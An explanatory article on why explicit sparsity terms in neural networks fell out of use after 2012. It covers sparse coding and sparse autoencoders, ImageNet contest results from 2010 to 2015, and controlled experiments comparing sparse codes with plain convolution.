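# Why explicit sparsity objectives declined in deep learning after 2012

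## Sparse pretraining before 2012 and the supervised training that replaced it

Artificial neural networks turn an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object in it, by passing numbers through layers of simple computing elements. From 2006 to about 2011, many researchers trained deep networks, which have several such layers, in two stages. The first stage used no labels, and in many versions its training objective included a term that favored sparsity, meaning that only a few elements are active for each input. In 2012 AlexNet, a network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton that was trained only on labeled images, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest. Over the next few years the sparsity term largely disappeared from mainstream practice, but other things disappeared along with it, so the dates alone don't show why.

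A unit, the computing element of a neural network, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function. The result is the unit's activation. *Sparse autoencoder* (Ng, 2011), a set of Stanford lecture notes, used the sigmoid function, which maps any total to a number between 0 and 1, and counted a unit as active when its activation was near 1 and inactive when it was near 0.

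A labelled dataset pairs each input with the right answer, such as a photograph with the label "cat". Supervised training runs an input through the network, measures the gap between the output and the label with a formula called the loss, and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this over the dataset many times. Unsupervised training has no labels, so it needs another target, which was usually the input itself.

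### Sparse coding

The idea of rebuilding an input from a few learned patterns came into the field from the study of vision. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked whether a preference for sparse descriptions could explain how cells in the visual cortex respond to images. Their cost had two parts, one for inaccuracy and one for spreading activity over many coefficients. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, a review of the field, write the standard form as

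minimise over h: ‖x − Wh‖² + λ‖h‖₁

Here x is the input vector, W is the dictionary, whose columns are learned patterns called atoms, and h is the code, which gives the amount of each atom to use. The first term is the squared error in reconstructing the input as a weighted sum of atoms. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values in the code, weighted by λ. Raising λ allows more reconstruction error in exchange for a smaller sum. At λ = 0 the objective does not favour sparse codes, and if λ is large enough, the all-zero code minimises it.

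The penalty uses the L1 sum instead of counting the non-zero entries directly. *Learning Deep Architectures for AI* (Bengio, 2009) explains that minimising the count means searching through combinations of atoms, which quickly becomes infeasible, while the L1 sum gives a convex problem (one with no false minima) and still tends to produce exact zeros.

Suppose the input is (1, 1) and the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1/√2, 1/√2), each of length one. The code (1, 1, 0) rebuilds the input exactly by adding the first two atoms. The code (0, 0, √2) also rebuilds it exactly, using only the diagonal atom, so the two codes differ only in their penalty. The L1 norm is 2 for (1, 1, 0) and about 1.41 for (0, 0, √2), so the penalty favors the code with one active entry.

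In this example, the full objective is minimized when the diagonal atom's coefficient is √2 − λ/2 (for moderate λ), slightly below √2, because shrinking the coefficient a little reduces the penalty more than it increases the error. An L1 penalty therefore shrinks the active coefficients as well as zeroing the others. The atoms must also have a fixed length. If the first two were ten times longer, the code (0.1, 0.1, 0) would rebuild the input with an L1 norm of only 0.2, without being any sparser. Bengio and colleagues note that without such a constraint the L1 penalty has no effect, since the dictionary can grow while the code shrinks.

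In the same example, a simple filter would multiply the input (1, 1) against each atom separately and give responses of 1, 1 and 1.41, so every atom matches to some degree. In sparse coding, each atom's coefficient depends on the others. Once the diagonal atom accounts for the input, the other two coefficients drop to zero, an effect statisticians call explaining away. But no simple one-pass formula gives the code, so the computer has to solve a new minimisation for every input, both while learning the dictionary and when encoding new images afterwards. Olshausen and Field did this for some 400,000 presentations of 16 × 16-pixel patches from natural scenes, adjusting the dictionary after every hundred. Most of their 192 atoms became small, oriented, edge-like patterns resembling those that real cortical cells respond to most strongly.

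### Sparse autoencoders

An autoencoder avoids the search. It is a network that learns to reproduce its own input: an encoder computes the hidden activations in a single pass and a decoder rebuilds the input from them. With as many hidden units as pixels, or more, it could simply copy the input across, so researchers added a restriction. Ng used the KL sparsity penalty, a cost on the gap between each unit's average activation ρ̂ and a small target ρ such as 0.05:

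sum over hidden units of ρ log(ρ/ρ̂) + (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ̂))

The penalty is zero when a unit's average activation equals the target and grows as the average moves away from it. Unlike the L1 penalty in sparse coding, it acts on each unit's average over the dataset, and with sigmoid units it produces activations that are near zero but never exactly zero. Ng's autoencoder, trained on 10 × 10 image patches with 100 hidden units, also learned edge detectors. Ng wrote that in computer vision the basic method could not compete with the best hand-designed features, though more sophisticated versions sometimes could.

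Researchers encouraged sparsity in many other ways. Some lowered the units' biases, and others penalised activations directly. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) replaced the penalty with a hard constraint, keeping only the k largest activations for each input. It still proposed using the resulting autoencoders for pretraining, a year after AlexNet. Few papers on sparse autoencoders used the L1 penalty. Bengio and colleagues remarked in 2012 that a clear comparison of the variants was still lacking. So researchers began to drop all of these methods before they had settled which form of sparsity worked best.

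### Pretraining layer by layer

Sparse coding and sparse autoencoders each learn one layer. The method that turned single layers into deep networks was greedy layer-wise pretraining, "greedy" because it settles each layer before starting on the next. Bengio gives the recipe for autoencoders, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Train one autoencoder on the raw, unlabelled inputs.
2. Feed its hidden activations, as if they were data, to a second autoencoder and train that.
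3. Repeat until the network has the desired number of layers.
4. Put an output layer on top that predicts labels.
5. Fine-tune: adjust all the weights together on labelled data.

Any sparsity penalty was applied during the first three steps, which made up the unlabelled stage. The standard fine-tuning loss measured only how well the network predicted the labels. Researchers who skipped the unlabelled stage therefore skipped the penalty too, whether or not they had a view on sparsity.

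Researchers used pretraining because training deep networks directly seemed not to work. Bengio reports that before 2006, networks with more than one or two hidden layers consistently did worse than shallower ones when training began from random weights. The exception was the convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position of an image. *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2010) attributes the difficulty to the dependence between layers, since the lower layers have to supply what the upper layers will eventually need while the upper layers are still changing. Pretraining gave each layer its own target. Researchers already disagreed about why that improved the final result. Erhan and colleagues argued that pretraining acted mainly as a guard against overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples at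 the expense of new ones.

Labels were also scarce for many tasks, while unlabelled images were plentiful. In 2011, unsupervised pretraining methods won two international contests in transfer learning, where a system must use what it learned from one set of categories to recognise another from a few labelled examples.

### What supervised training used instead

Three techniques made it easier to train deep networks with supervision alone. The first was the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, x), so it leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into exact zeros. *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011) reported that deep ReLU networks could reach their best performance without unsupervised pretraining when labelled data were plentiful. These networks were also implicitly sparse, because their zeros came from the shape of the function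 and required no extra term in the loss.

To reduce overfitting, dropout sets randomly chosen units to zero at each training step, so that no unit can rely on particular others being present. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) omitted each hidden unit with probability one half during training, then used all of them at test time with their outgoing weights halved. These zeros are random and temporary, so they do not form a sparse description of the input, though they may affect the remaining activations.

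Data augmentation reduces overfitting by enlarging a labelled dataset with altered copies of its images, such as shifted or mirrored ones, that keep the original labels.

All of these techniques can be combined with pretraining. On MNIST, a benchmark with 10,000 handwritten test digits, Hinton and colleagues took 160 errors as the best published result for a standard network without pretraining or other aids, and dropout lowered that to about 110. A pretrained network made 118 errors after ordinary fine-tuning and 92 after fine-tuning with dropout. The networks differed in size, so the comparison is rough, but on these figures dropout alone did slightly better than pretraining alone, and combining them did best. By 2012, pretraining had become optional on this task, though it still helped.

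### Three things that declined together

Accounts of this period often speak of "sparse coding" or "pretraining" going out of fashion as if these were one event. Three separate practices declined:

- the sparsity term, a penalty or constraint whose purpose is to make activations sparse;
- the unsupervised stage, in which a network first trains on unlabelled data;
- per-input optimisation, the search for a code that sparse coding runs afresh for each input.

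A method can have any one of them without having all three.

| Method | Sparsity term | Unsupervised stage | Per-input optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding, then a classifier | yes | yes | yes |
| Stacked sparse autoencoders, then fine-tuning | yes | yes | no |
| Stacked denoising autoencoders, then fine-tuning | no | yes | no |
| Supervised network with an L1 penalty on activations | yes | no | no |
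| AlexNet | no | no | no |

The denoising autoencoder in the third row learns to restore a deliberately corrupted input, and the corruption takes the place of a sparsity penalty. Bengio describes a series of hybrid models that searched for a code during training but also trained an encoder to predict it.

In the chapter *Representation Learning* of their textbook *Deep Learning*, Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville wrote that unsupervised pretraining had been "largely abandoned" outside language processing, because supervised networks with dropout or similar techniques did better on medium-sized labelled datasets and Bayesian methods did better on very small ones. These comparisons concern unsupervised pretraining, so they leave open whether a sparsity term would have helped the supervised networks that replaced it. The exception for language also suggests that pretraining and sparsity are separate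 questions, since researchers there kept learning word representations from unlabelled text without needing a sparsity term.

Comparing the fourth row of the table with the same network without the penalty best isolates the effect of the sparsity term. Comparing the first row with the last does not isolate it, because everything changes at once.

### Three candidate explanations

The simplest explanation is that people stopped using sparsity terms because they did not make networks classify more accurately. If so, adding a sparsity term to an otherwise identical network should leave its test error about the same or raise it, at least where labels are plentiful. Penalties that need little computation should also have disappeared along with those that need a lot. Sparse activations may be of no use for classification, or they may be useful but ReLUs may already supply enough of them. In the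 second case, forcing a ReLU network to have dense activations should make it less accurate, while adding an explicit sparsity penalty should improve it little.

Another possible explanation is that sparse codes were accurate enough but took too much computation or tuning to keep up as datasets and networks grew. Sparse coding is the clearest candidate, since Bengio warned that finding its codes could be hundreds of times slower than running an ordinary encoder. If this explanation is right, sparse methods should have been competitively accurate in experiments small enough to run, methods that optimise a code for each input should have declined first and most, and sparse methods should have returned once computation became more available. Sparse autoencoders fit this explanation less well. According to Ng, the KL penalty needs each unit's average activation before the weights can change,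 which on a large dataset means two forward passes per example instead of one. That is far less than a factor of hundreds, so if computation were the whole explanation, the KL penalty should have outlasted sparse coding by a good margin.

The remaining candidate explanation is that interpretability, the aim of understanding what a network's internal activations represent, was not yet a goal. Sparse codes may be easier for people to read, but that doesn't count in a contest scored on error rates. If this explanation is right, papers from before 2012 should defend sparsity mainly by its accuracy, efficiency or likeness to the brain, and explicit sparsity should return among researchers who wanted to inspect networks, even at some loss of performance. Bengio's 2009 text is a partial counterexample, because it argued that individual parts of a sparse code should be easy to interpret. But its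 reason was that the code serves as input to further processing, so this would help the next stage of the system more than a human reader.

These explanations can all be partly true. Accuracy is hard to separate from effort and computation, because a gain of half a percentage point may justify a penalty that takes one extra line of code but not one that makes training take ten times as long. The interpretability explanation is also incomplete by itself. Researchers before 2012 had other reasons for using sparsity, so the lack of an interpretability motive explains the decline only if those reasons had stopped being good enough, either because sparsity did not improve accuracy or because it took too much effort or computation.

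## What the benchmark record from 2010 to 2015 shows

The usual evidence that supervised networks overtook sparse methods is the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, an annual contest that began in 2010. The organisers gave every team the same training set of about 1.2 million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories, and scored the entries on separate test images. In their retrospective, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues explain why the main score is the top-5 error. Each photograph has only one label but may show several objects, so a program may name five categories and is wrong only if none matches the label. Top-1 error uses only the first guess.

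### What won in 2010

Eleven teams entered the first ImageNet contest in 2010. *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2010* (Berg, Li and Deng, 2010) ranks their results by method. "Descriptor coding" came first with 28% error, and the Fisher kernel, a method from Xerox, came second with 34%. Two years later, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton tested their network, AlexNet, on the same 2010 images and compared it with the two best earlier results. Their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, describes the 2010 winner as an average of six sparse-coding models.

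| Method, on the 2010 test images | Top-1 error | Top-5 error | Top-5 error of its best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC-UIUC, six models averaged (2010) | 47.1% | 28.2% | about 35% |
| Fisher vectors, two models averaged (2011) | 45.7% | 25.7% | 32.1% |
| AlexNet, one network (2012) | 37.5% | 17.0% | 17.0% |

The last column is the fairer comparison, since averaging several models nearly always helps. On that measure AlexNet roughly halved the error.

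The winning team came from NEC Labs, the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign (UIUC) and Rutgers, and its system contained no neural network. Lin, Lv and colleagues (2010), in *ImageNet classification*, the team's slides, lay out four steps:

1. Compute descriptors on a dense grid of patches. A descriptor is a short list of numbers that summarises a patch by a fixed recipe, such as counting the edges that run in each direction.
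2. Code each descriptor against a dictionary.
3. Pool the codes over regions of the image and join the results into one vector, with between about 80,000 and 260,000 entries.
4. Train a linear classifier on these vectors for each category.

Three of the six models used local coordinate coding in the second step. Lin and colleagues give its objective, a variant of the one for sparse coding, as

minimise over z: ½‖x − Bz‖² + λ Σ ‖x − bᵢ‖² |zᵢ|

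Here x is a descriptor, B is the dictionary, bᵢ is one of its atoms and z is the code. The last term is still an L1 penalty, but it weights each coefficient by the squared distance between its atom and the descriptor. Doubling an atom's distance quadruples the penalty per unit of coefficient, so the code tends to use only nearby atoms.

The team didn't minimise even this objective exactly. To save time, it used a shortcut from *Locality-Constrained Linear Coding for Image Classification* (Wang et al., 2010). The shortcut finds the few atoms nearest to the descriptor, fits their coefficients by least squares and sets all other coefficients to zero. This produced sparse codes, but the team had already dropped the search that defines sparse coding.

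The other three models used super-vector coding, which Zhou, Yu and colleagues introduced in *Image Classification using Super-Vector Coding of Local Image Descriptors* (2010). This method assigns each descriptor to its nearest dictionary entry and records the difference between them. The pooled vectors were not usefully sparse. Each super-vector training set filled more than a terabyte, about what storing every value, including zeros, would take, while the local coordinate sets took 167 to 260 gigabytes in a sparse format. The description "six sparse-coding models" is therefore too broad. The slides give no separate score for the three local coordinate models.

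The NEC-UIUC system also differs from sparse pretraining, where the network learns its own filters and fine-tuning adjusts them. People designed the system's descriptors, and the labels affected only the final linear classifier. Its score is evidence about sparse codes as a middle step in a hand-built pipeline, but it provides almost none about sparsity terms in neural networks.

### Sparse coding lost the lead in 2011

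In 2011 Sánchez and Perronnin overtook NEC-UIUC with Fisher vectors, another method that didn't use a neural network. Their paper, *High-Dimensional Signature Compression for Large-Scale Image Classification*, reported a top-5 error of 25.7% on the 2010 images. A Fisher vector starts from a statistical model that groups descriptors into clusters. For each cluster, it records how the average and spread of one image's descriptors differ from the model's. No part of the method pushes entries towards zero. About half were zero anyway, because some clusters matched no descriptors in a given image, but Sánchez and Perronnin called the vectors dense. Their group at Xerox also won the 2011 contest, with 25.8% error.

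Sparse coding lost the lead a year before AlexNet to another pipeline of hand-designed descriptors and linear classifiers, so deep learning can't explain that loss.

It's less clear that density explains the lead of 2.5 percentage points, which could easily come from other differences between the two systems. Sánchez and Perronnin used about 10,000 patches per image, vectors of about 524,000 entries and a second model built on colour, whereas the NEC-UIUC slides list shorter vectors and only edge and texture descriptors. Sánchez and Perronnin's own experiments suggest that vector length matters. Making the vector sixteen times longer raised top-5 accuracy from 97.5% to 98.2% with 10 categories, but from 32.7% to 46.2% with 1,000.

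### A sparse network on ImageNet

One large sparsely pretrained network did set an ImageNet record, though outside the contest. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, trained a nine-layer autoencoder with a billion weights on frames from 10 million YouTube videos, without labels. Its objective added a sparsity term to the reconstruction error:

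λ Σ √(ε + pooled squared activations), with λ = 0.1

The sum runs over small groups of neighbouring units, and ε is a small constant. The square root makes each group's total behave much like an absolute value, so the term works as an L1 penalty on groups and favours having few active at once. Le and colleagues then trained the network on labels, and it correctly classified 15.8% of images into about 22,000 categories, a 70% relative improvement on the previous best.

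Le and colleagues presented this result at a conference in 2012, a few months before AlexNet won the ImageNet competition. Sparse pretraining was therefore not yet visibly declining when supervised training displaced it. AlexNet's nearest equivalent figure is 32.6% accuracy on an older version of ImageNet with 10,184 categories. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because choosing among half as many categories is easier. Sparsity also wasn't the only difference between the networks, since Le and colleagues' network had separate filters for each position in the image, while AlexNet was convolutional.

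### AlexNet

AlexNet has eight layers with learned weights. The first five are convolutional. Layer one has 96 filters of 11 × 11 pixels, layer two has 256 of 5 × 5, and layers three to five have 384, 384 and 256 of 3 × 3. The next two layers have 4,096 units each and are fully connected, meaning each unit receives input from the whole previous layer. The output layer has one unit per category. Every hidden layer uses ReLUs. After the first, second and fifth layers, max-pooling keeps only the largest activation in each 3 × 3 neighbourhood. The first two layers also include local response normalisation, which reduces a unit's activation when other filters respond strongly at the same position. The network has about 650,000 units and 60 million parameters.

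Krizhevsky and colleagues had only 1.2 million labelled images to train a network with sixty million parameters, so they put much of their effort into preventing overfitting. They shrank every photograph to 256 × 256 pixels and trained on random 224 × 224 crops and their mirror images, which multiplied the training set by 2,048, although the copies were very similar. They also shifted the colours of each image at random, which lowered top-1 error by more than one percentage point. They applied dropout with probability one half in the first two fully connected layers.

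Their rule for updating a weight w was:

v ← 0.9v − 0.0005·ε·w − ε·∂L/∂w

w ← w + v

L is the classification loss, averaged over a batch of 128 images, and depends only on the probability the network gives to the correct label. The learning rate ε sets the step size, and v carries over part of the previous step. The middle term in the first line is weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that it lowered even the training error. But it penalises only weights, and a network with small weights can still have most of its units active. A penalty on activations would have been an extra term in L, which contains only the classification loss.

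AlexNet also had no unsupervised pretraining. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) called the model "entirely supervised" on their contest slides, and its filters started as random noise. They wrote in their paper that they left out pretraining for simplicity, although they expected it to help.

The winning team in the 2012 contest reported 15.3% top-5 error, against 26.2% for the runner-up, which used Fisher vectors. It got this result by averaging seven networks. A single network had 18.2% error, and an average of five had 16.4%, the team's official score using only the contest's data. The team first trained the other two networks on the whole ImageNet release of autumn 2011, about 15 million images in 22,000 categories, and then fine-tuned them on the contest images. One network trained this way, with an extra convolutional layer, had 16.6% error.

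The best AlexNet entry kept the two-stage training of earlier years, but its first stage, which the paper calls pretraining, used 15 million labelled images. Before 2012, that stage had used unlabelled data and was the usual place for a sparsity term.

### The contests from 2013 to 2015

| Year | Winner in classification | Type of system | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC-UIUC | coded descriptors | 28.2% |
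| 2011 | Xerox | Fisher vectors | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | convolutional network | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | convolutional networks | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | convolutional network | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | convolutional network | 3.57% |

The figures up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues' retrospective and are for entries trained only on the contest's own data. The retrospective stops there, so the 2015 figure comes from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and another 90 in 2012, so small differences between the first three rows mean little. The dataset stayed the same from 2012 to 2014.

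Other teams quickly switched to deep convolutional networks. In 2013 the contest drew 24 teams, more than in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used these networks. By 2014 almost all did. The Oxford group VGG entered Fisher vectors in 2012 and had an error rate of 27.0%. In 2014 it came second with an error rate of 7.3%, using convolutional networks of up to 19 layers.

Matthew Zeiler, whose company Clarifai won the 2013 competition, had used sparse coding himself. In 2010 he helped build an unsupervised "deconvolutional" network that relied on it, according to *An Analysis of Unsupervised Pre-training in Light of Recent Advances* (Paine, Khorrami and colleagues, 2014). By 2013 he was using such networks to study other networks. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus attached one to a trained supervised network to see which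 image patterns activated each filter. It played no part in the learning. The pictures revealed faults in AlexNet's first two layers, and the error fell after Zeiler and Fergus made the first-layer filters smaller and spaced them more closely. So at least one leading researcher did want to look inside networks in 2013, and he did it without making their activations sparse.

### CIFAR-10 and STL-10

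Paine and colleagues also collected published scores on two smaller benchmarks. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 labelled training images, each 32 × 32 pixels, in ten categories. The best unsupervised methods in their table reached 82% to 83% accuracy. NOMP, a sparse coding method by Tsung-Han Lin and H. T. Kung, scored highest among them at 82.9%. Maxout networks, which are supervised, reached 90.65%, and two later supervised networks passed 91%.

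Part of that gap came from the age of the methods. Paine and colleagues' pretrained network, which used ReLUs, dropout and data augmentation but no sparsity penalty, scored 86.44%, about halfway between NOMP and maxout. Many of the older unsupervised entries used none of those three techniques, so their scores understate what an unsupervised stage could do in a 2014 network. CIFAR-10 also suits supervised training because every training image is labelled, which leaves no additional images for an unsupervised stage to learn from.

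STL-10 was designed for unsupervised learning. It has 100,000 unlabelled images, but each standard test allows only 1,000 labelled images for training.

| Method on STL-10 | Unlabelled stage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network with dropout and basic augmentation | no | 62.0% |
| Hierarchical matching pursuit (sparse coding) | yes | 64.5% |
| NOMP (sparse coding) | yes | 67.9% |
| The same convolutional network with colour augmentation added | no | 68.5% |
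| Supervised network with automated tuning | no | 70.1% |
| Exemplar CNN | yes | 72.8% |

Here both sparse coding methods beat an ordinary supervised network that had dropout and basic augmentation. The network matched NOMP only with colour augmentation, and the remaining difference of 0.6 points is within the margins of error. If sparse codes were simply poor representations for recognising objects, both methods should have scored lower than the network here too.

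However, the top method, Exemplar CNN, had no sparsity term. It makes many distorted copies of each unlabelled patch and trains a network to recognise which copies came from the same original. Unlabelled images were useful when labels were scarce, but by 2014 sparse coding was no longer the best way to use them.

### Why the scores cannot isolate sparsity

NEC-UIUC and AlexNet trained on the same labelled photographs, so the number of labels does not explain the difference between their scores on the 2010 images. NEC-UIUC used the labels only to set the weights of its final classifier, while AlexNet used them to train every filter, including those applied directly to the pixels. AlexNet also had far more learned layers, used ReLUs and dropout, and was trained on graphics processors (GPUs), which made it practical to train a network of that size. The coding step was only one of several differences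 between the two winning entries.

Krizhevsky and colleagues measured the effects of some of these components separately. Removing any of the middle convolutional layers lowered top-1 accuracy by about two points. Accuracy was 1.7 points lower in a network with half as many filters in most convolutional layers, and 0.4 points lower with non-overlapping pooling. They didn't test a sparsity term this way, so their results don't show whether one would have helped or hurt AlexNet.

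Across the field, the supply of labels did grow. Before ImageNet, according to Krizhevsky and colleagues, labelled datasets mostly contained tens of thousands of images. Zeiler and Fergus showed how much this mattered on Caltech-101, an older benchmark. Their convolutional network reached 46.5% accuracy when trained from scratch on 30 images per category, and 86.5% when they kept the filters learned from ImageNet's labels and retrained only the final classifier. A researcher comparing a supervised network with a sparsely pretrained one in 2008 would have had few labels, in conditions similar to the training from scratch, and could reasonably have preferred pretraining.

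Researchers who saw AlexNet succeed credited several causes. Zeiler and Fergus named large labelled datasets, GPUs and better regularisation such as dropout. A former sceptic from computer vision, introducing a reprint of the AlexNet paper in Communications of the ACM, recalled that unsupervised techniques had brought little success on the benchmarks the field cared about, and gave much of the credit for AlexNet to data and computing power. In an interview quoted in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, said that neural networks, big data and GPU computing had converged for the first time. None of them mentioned the removal of a sparsity term as a cause, but they were explaining AlexNet's success, not the decline of sparsity penalties.

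The contests after 2012 add less evidence than their number suggests, because teams chose their entries after seeing AlexNet win. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated that the gap between first and second place each year was far too large to come from the choice of test images, but their calculation doesn't account for how teams chose their entries. Many teams started from AlexNet's design, which had no sparsity term. The published tables contain no pair of entries that differ only in a penalty on activations, so nobody could have learned from the contest whether such a penalty would have improved these networks.

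## Experiments comparing sparse codes with plain convolution

Experiments that varied sparsity and held everything else fixed give better evidence than the contests. Rigamonti, Brown and Lepetit, at EPFL in Lausanne, ran the most direct one in 2011. For *Are Sparse Representations Really Relevant for Image Classification?*, they built one recognition system and varied how sparse its features were. They knew of no earlier study showing that sparse representations worked better than dense ones for recognising objects, although the field had been using sparse ones for years.

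### The pipeline

Most of the tests used CIFAR-10, converted to greyscale. Others used Caltech-101, with 15 or 30 training images per category. The system first whitened each image, which removes correlations between neighbouring pixels. It then had five parts:

1. **Filters.** Each bank held 48 or 49 small filters. Rigamonti and colleagues learned one bank from images without labels, using Olshausen and Field's sparse coding objective. They took another, the hand-designed Leung-Malik bank of edge and spot detectors, from earlier work, and filled a third with random numbers.
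2. **Feature extraction.** This produces one map of coefficients per filter, showing how strongly the filter is present at each position.
3. **Rectification.** The most accurate version split each coefficient t into two numbers, max(0, t) and max(0, −t).
4. **Pooling.** The best version blurred each map over 5 × 5 positions and then shrank it by a factor of four.
5. **Classifier.** After compressing the pooled features, the system passed them to a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier trained on the labels.

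The main comparison changed only the feature extraction. Plain convolution slides each filter fⱼ over the image x and records the response, tⱼ = fⱼ ∗ x. The sparse version instead solves

minimise over t: ‖x − Σⱼ fⱼ ∗ tⱼ‖² + λ Σⱼ ‖tⱼ‖₁

Rigamonti and colleagues used a sparse coding objective with convolution in place of the matrix product, so it codes a whole image at once. They minimised this objective by gradient descent, starting from the output of plain convolution. The sparse code is therefore that output after further optimisation, and the experiment tests whether the further optimisation helps.

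The experiments also included matching pursuit, which has no L1 penalty. It finds the filter and position that best match the image, subtracts that filter's contribution, and repeats on what is left until it has used a fixed number of coefficients.

### Accuracy fell as the codes became sparser

With very little noise in the images, plain convolution classified 69.44% of them correctly. The sparse code with the weakest penalty, which left 83% of its coefficients non-zero, reached 68.66%. Accuracy fell steadily as the penalty λ rose, to 54.37% when only 11% of the coefficients were non-zero.

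The gap between 69.44% and 68.66% is small. For comparison, the score of the group's best system had a standard deviation of 0.27 points across five random data splits. The 15-point drop at the sparse end is far too large to be due to chance.

Rigamonti and colleagues then added heavier noise, either Gaussian noise (random variation in every pixel) or straight lines drawn across the image. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with the share of non-zero coefficients in brackets.

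| Noise | Plain convolution | Sparse code, λ = 0.0005 | Sparse code, λ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak Gaussian | 69.44% | 67.07% (58%) | 54.37% (11%) |
| Strong Gaussian | 60.30% | 63.54% (69%) | 59.94% (17%) |
| One line | 48.53% | 47.00% (51%) | 31.75% (9%) |
| One to three lines | 35.20% | 33.51% (49%) | 15.08% (9%) |

Under strong Gaussian noise, a moderately sparse code beat convolution by more than three points. Such noise adds many small responses, which the L1 penalty removes. Lines have the opposite effect because they are strong, simple patterns. The code uses its few coefficients to represent them and represents the object poorly. Sparse codes can therefore help recognition, but the photographs in the standard benchmarks are mostly clean, so this advantage had little chance to appear.

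On Caltech-101, convolution again did at least as well as the sparse codes. However, the classifier in that test first matched the features to a dictionary of 500 typical patterns, which is itself an extreme kind of sparse coding. *On the Relevance of Sparsity for Image Classification* (Rigamonti, Lepetit and colleagues, 2014) repeated the test with a classifier that used the pooled features directly, and convolution still matched the sparse codes.

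Matching pursuit did much worse than plain convolution in *Is Sparsity Really Relevant for Image Classification?* (Rigamonti, Brown and Lepetit, 2010), a technical report that tested both on CIFAR-10 images shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels. Convolution scored 66.04%, and a code computed by gradient descent, with 46% of its coefficients non-zero, scored 65.25%. Matching pursuit, with 4% to 6% of its coefficients non-zero, scored 45% to 46%.

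Extreme sparsity explains only part of that. In the 2011 paper, matching pursuit was also well behind gradient descent when both used the same number of coefficients and rebuilt the image about equally well. Rigamonti and colleagues suggested that matching pursuit picks out details peculiar to one image, so that two photographs of trucks may share few active coefficients. If so, the number of zeros in a code is a poor guide to how useful the code is to a classifier. Which coefficients remain active also matters, and neither method used the labels to choose them.

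### Rectification and pooling

Half the entries in the convolution features were zeros before pooling, because each coefficient t was split into max(0, t) and max(0, −t), one of which is always zero. Both functions are ReLUs, so the experiment compared explicit sparsity with the implicit sparsity of a rectifier. Adding explicit sparsity did not improve performance on clean images.

In the 2010 report, rectification itself greatly improved the convolution system's score, from 43.96% without it to 59.56% with absolute values and 66.04% with split signs. Unlike taking absolute values, splitting the signs produces zeros, keeps the sign of each response and doubles the number of features. Either of the last two changes could account for the further gain, so it may not come from the zeros.

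Pooling then removed most of the zeros from nearly every version. In a sparse code with 12% of its coefficients non-zero, splitting the signs halves that share to 6%, and each pooled value averages 25 neighbouring positions. If the non-zero entries fell independently, all 25 would be zero with probability 0.94²⁵, or about 21%, so about 79% of the pooled values would be non-zero. Rigamonti and colleagues measured 81%, and 98% for the code that started at 46%. They concluded that sparsity in such systems is only temporary. Their own matching pursuit codes were an exception, but these codes, with only 33% to 38% of values non-zero after pooling, were the least accurate of all.

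This test may have been unfair to sparse coding, because pooling could have destroyed the sparsity before the classifier could use it. The 2014 paper includes a second task, labelling each pixel of a retinal scan as blood vessel or background, for which Rigamonti and colleagues left out both rectification and pooling. Plain convolution still did better than the sparse codes, which partly answers the objection, although the published comparison covers a single scan.

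The compression step is harder to defend, because supporters of sparse codes expected them to make categories easy to separate in spaces with very many dimensions, and this system usually reduced its features to 20 to 70 numbers before classifying them. Rigamonti and colleagues also tried a simple nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training image. With this classifier, the sparse code was slightly more accurate than plain convolution, both without compression (41.72% against 39.94%) and with compression (45.91% against 44.50%). The SVM was at least 19 points more accurate in every case, but the sparse code's advantage disappeared when it was used. Sparse codes may have made the categories somewhat easier to separate, but only enough to help a weaker classifier.

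### Learning filters and encoding images

Rigamonti and colleagues concluded that sparsity did not help when encoding an image with given filters but was important when learning the filters. The best results came from learning filters under a strong sparsity penalty and then applying them by plain convolution. For the filters learned on CIFAR-10, the 2014 paper used a penalty weight of λ = 2, thousands of times the values that were tolerable when encoding.

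The sparsity penalty has different effects when learning filters and when computing their responses. A large dictionary can reconstruct an image in many ways, so training for accurate reconstruction alone does little to determine which pattern each filter learns. Adding a sparsity penalty favours filters that each account for a common structure, such as an edge. Once learned, edge filters respond to edges whether or not a penalty is applied to their responses.

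The evidence for the second half of the conclusion is weaker than for the first. With plain convolution, the 2010 report gives 66.04% for the learned filters, 63.60% for the hand-designed Leung-Malik bank and 54.36% for random filters. The 12-point gap shows that learned filters beat random ones, but all the learned filters in this comparison were trained with a sparsity penalty, and another unsupervised objective might have done as well. The Leung-Malik filters came within 2.5 points of the learned ones when the images were whitened. Without whitening, they did worse than random filters on whitened images.

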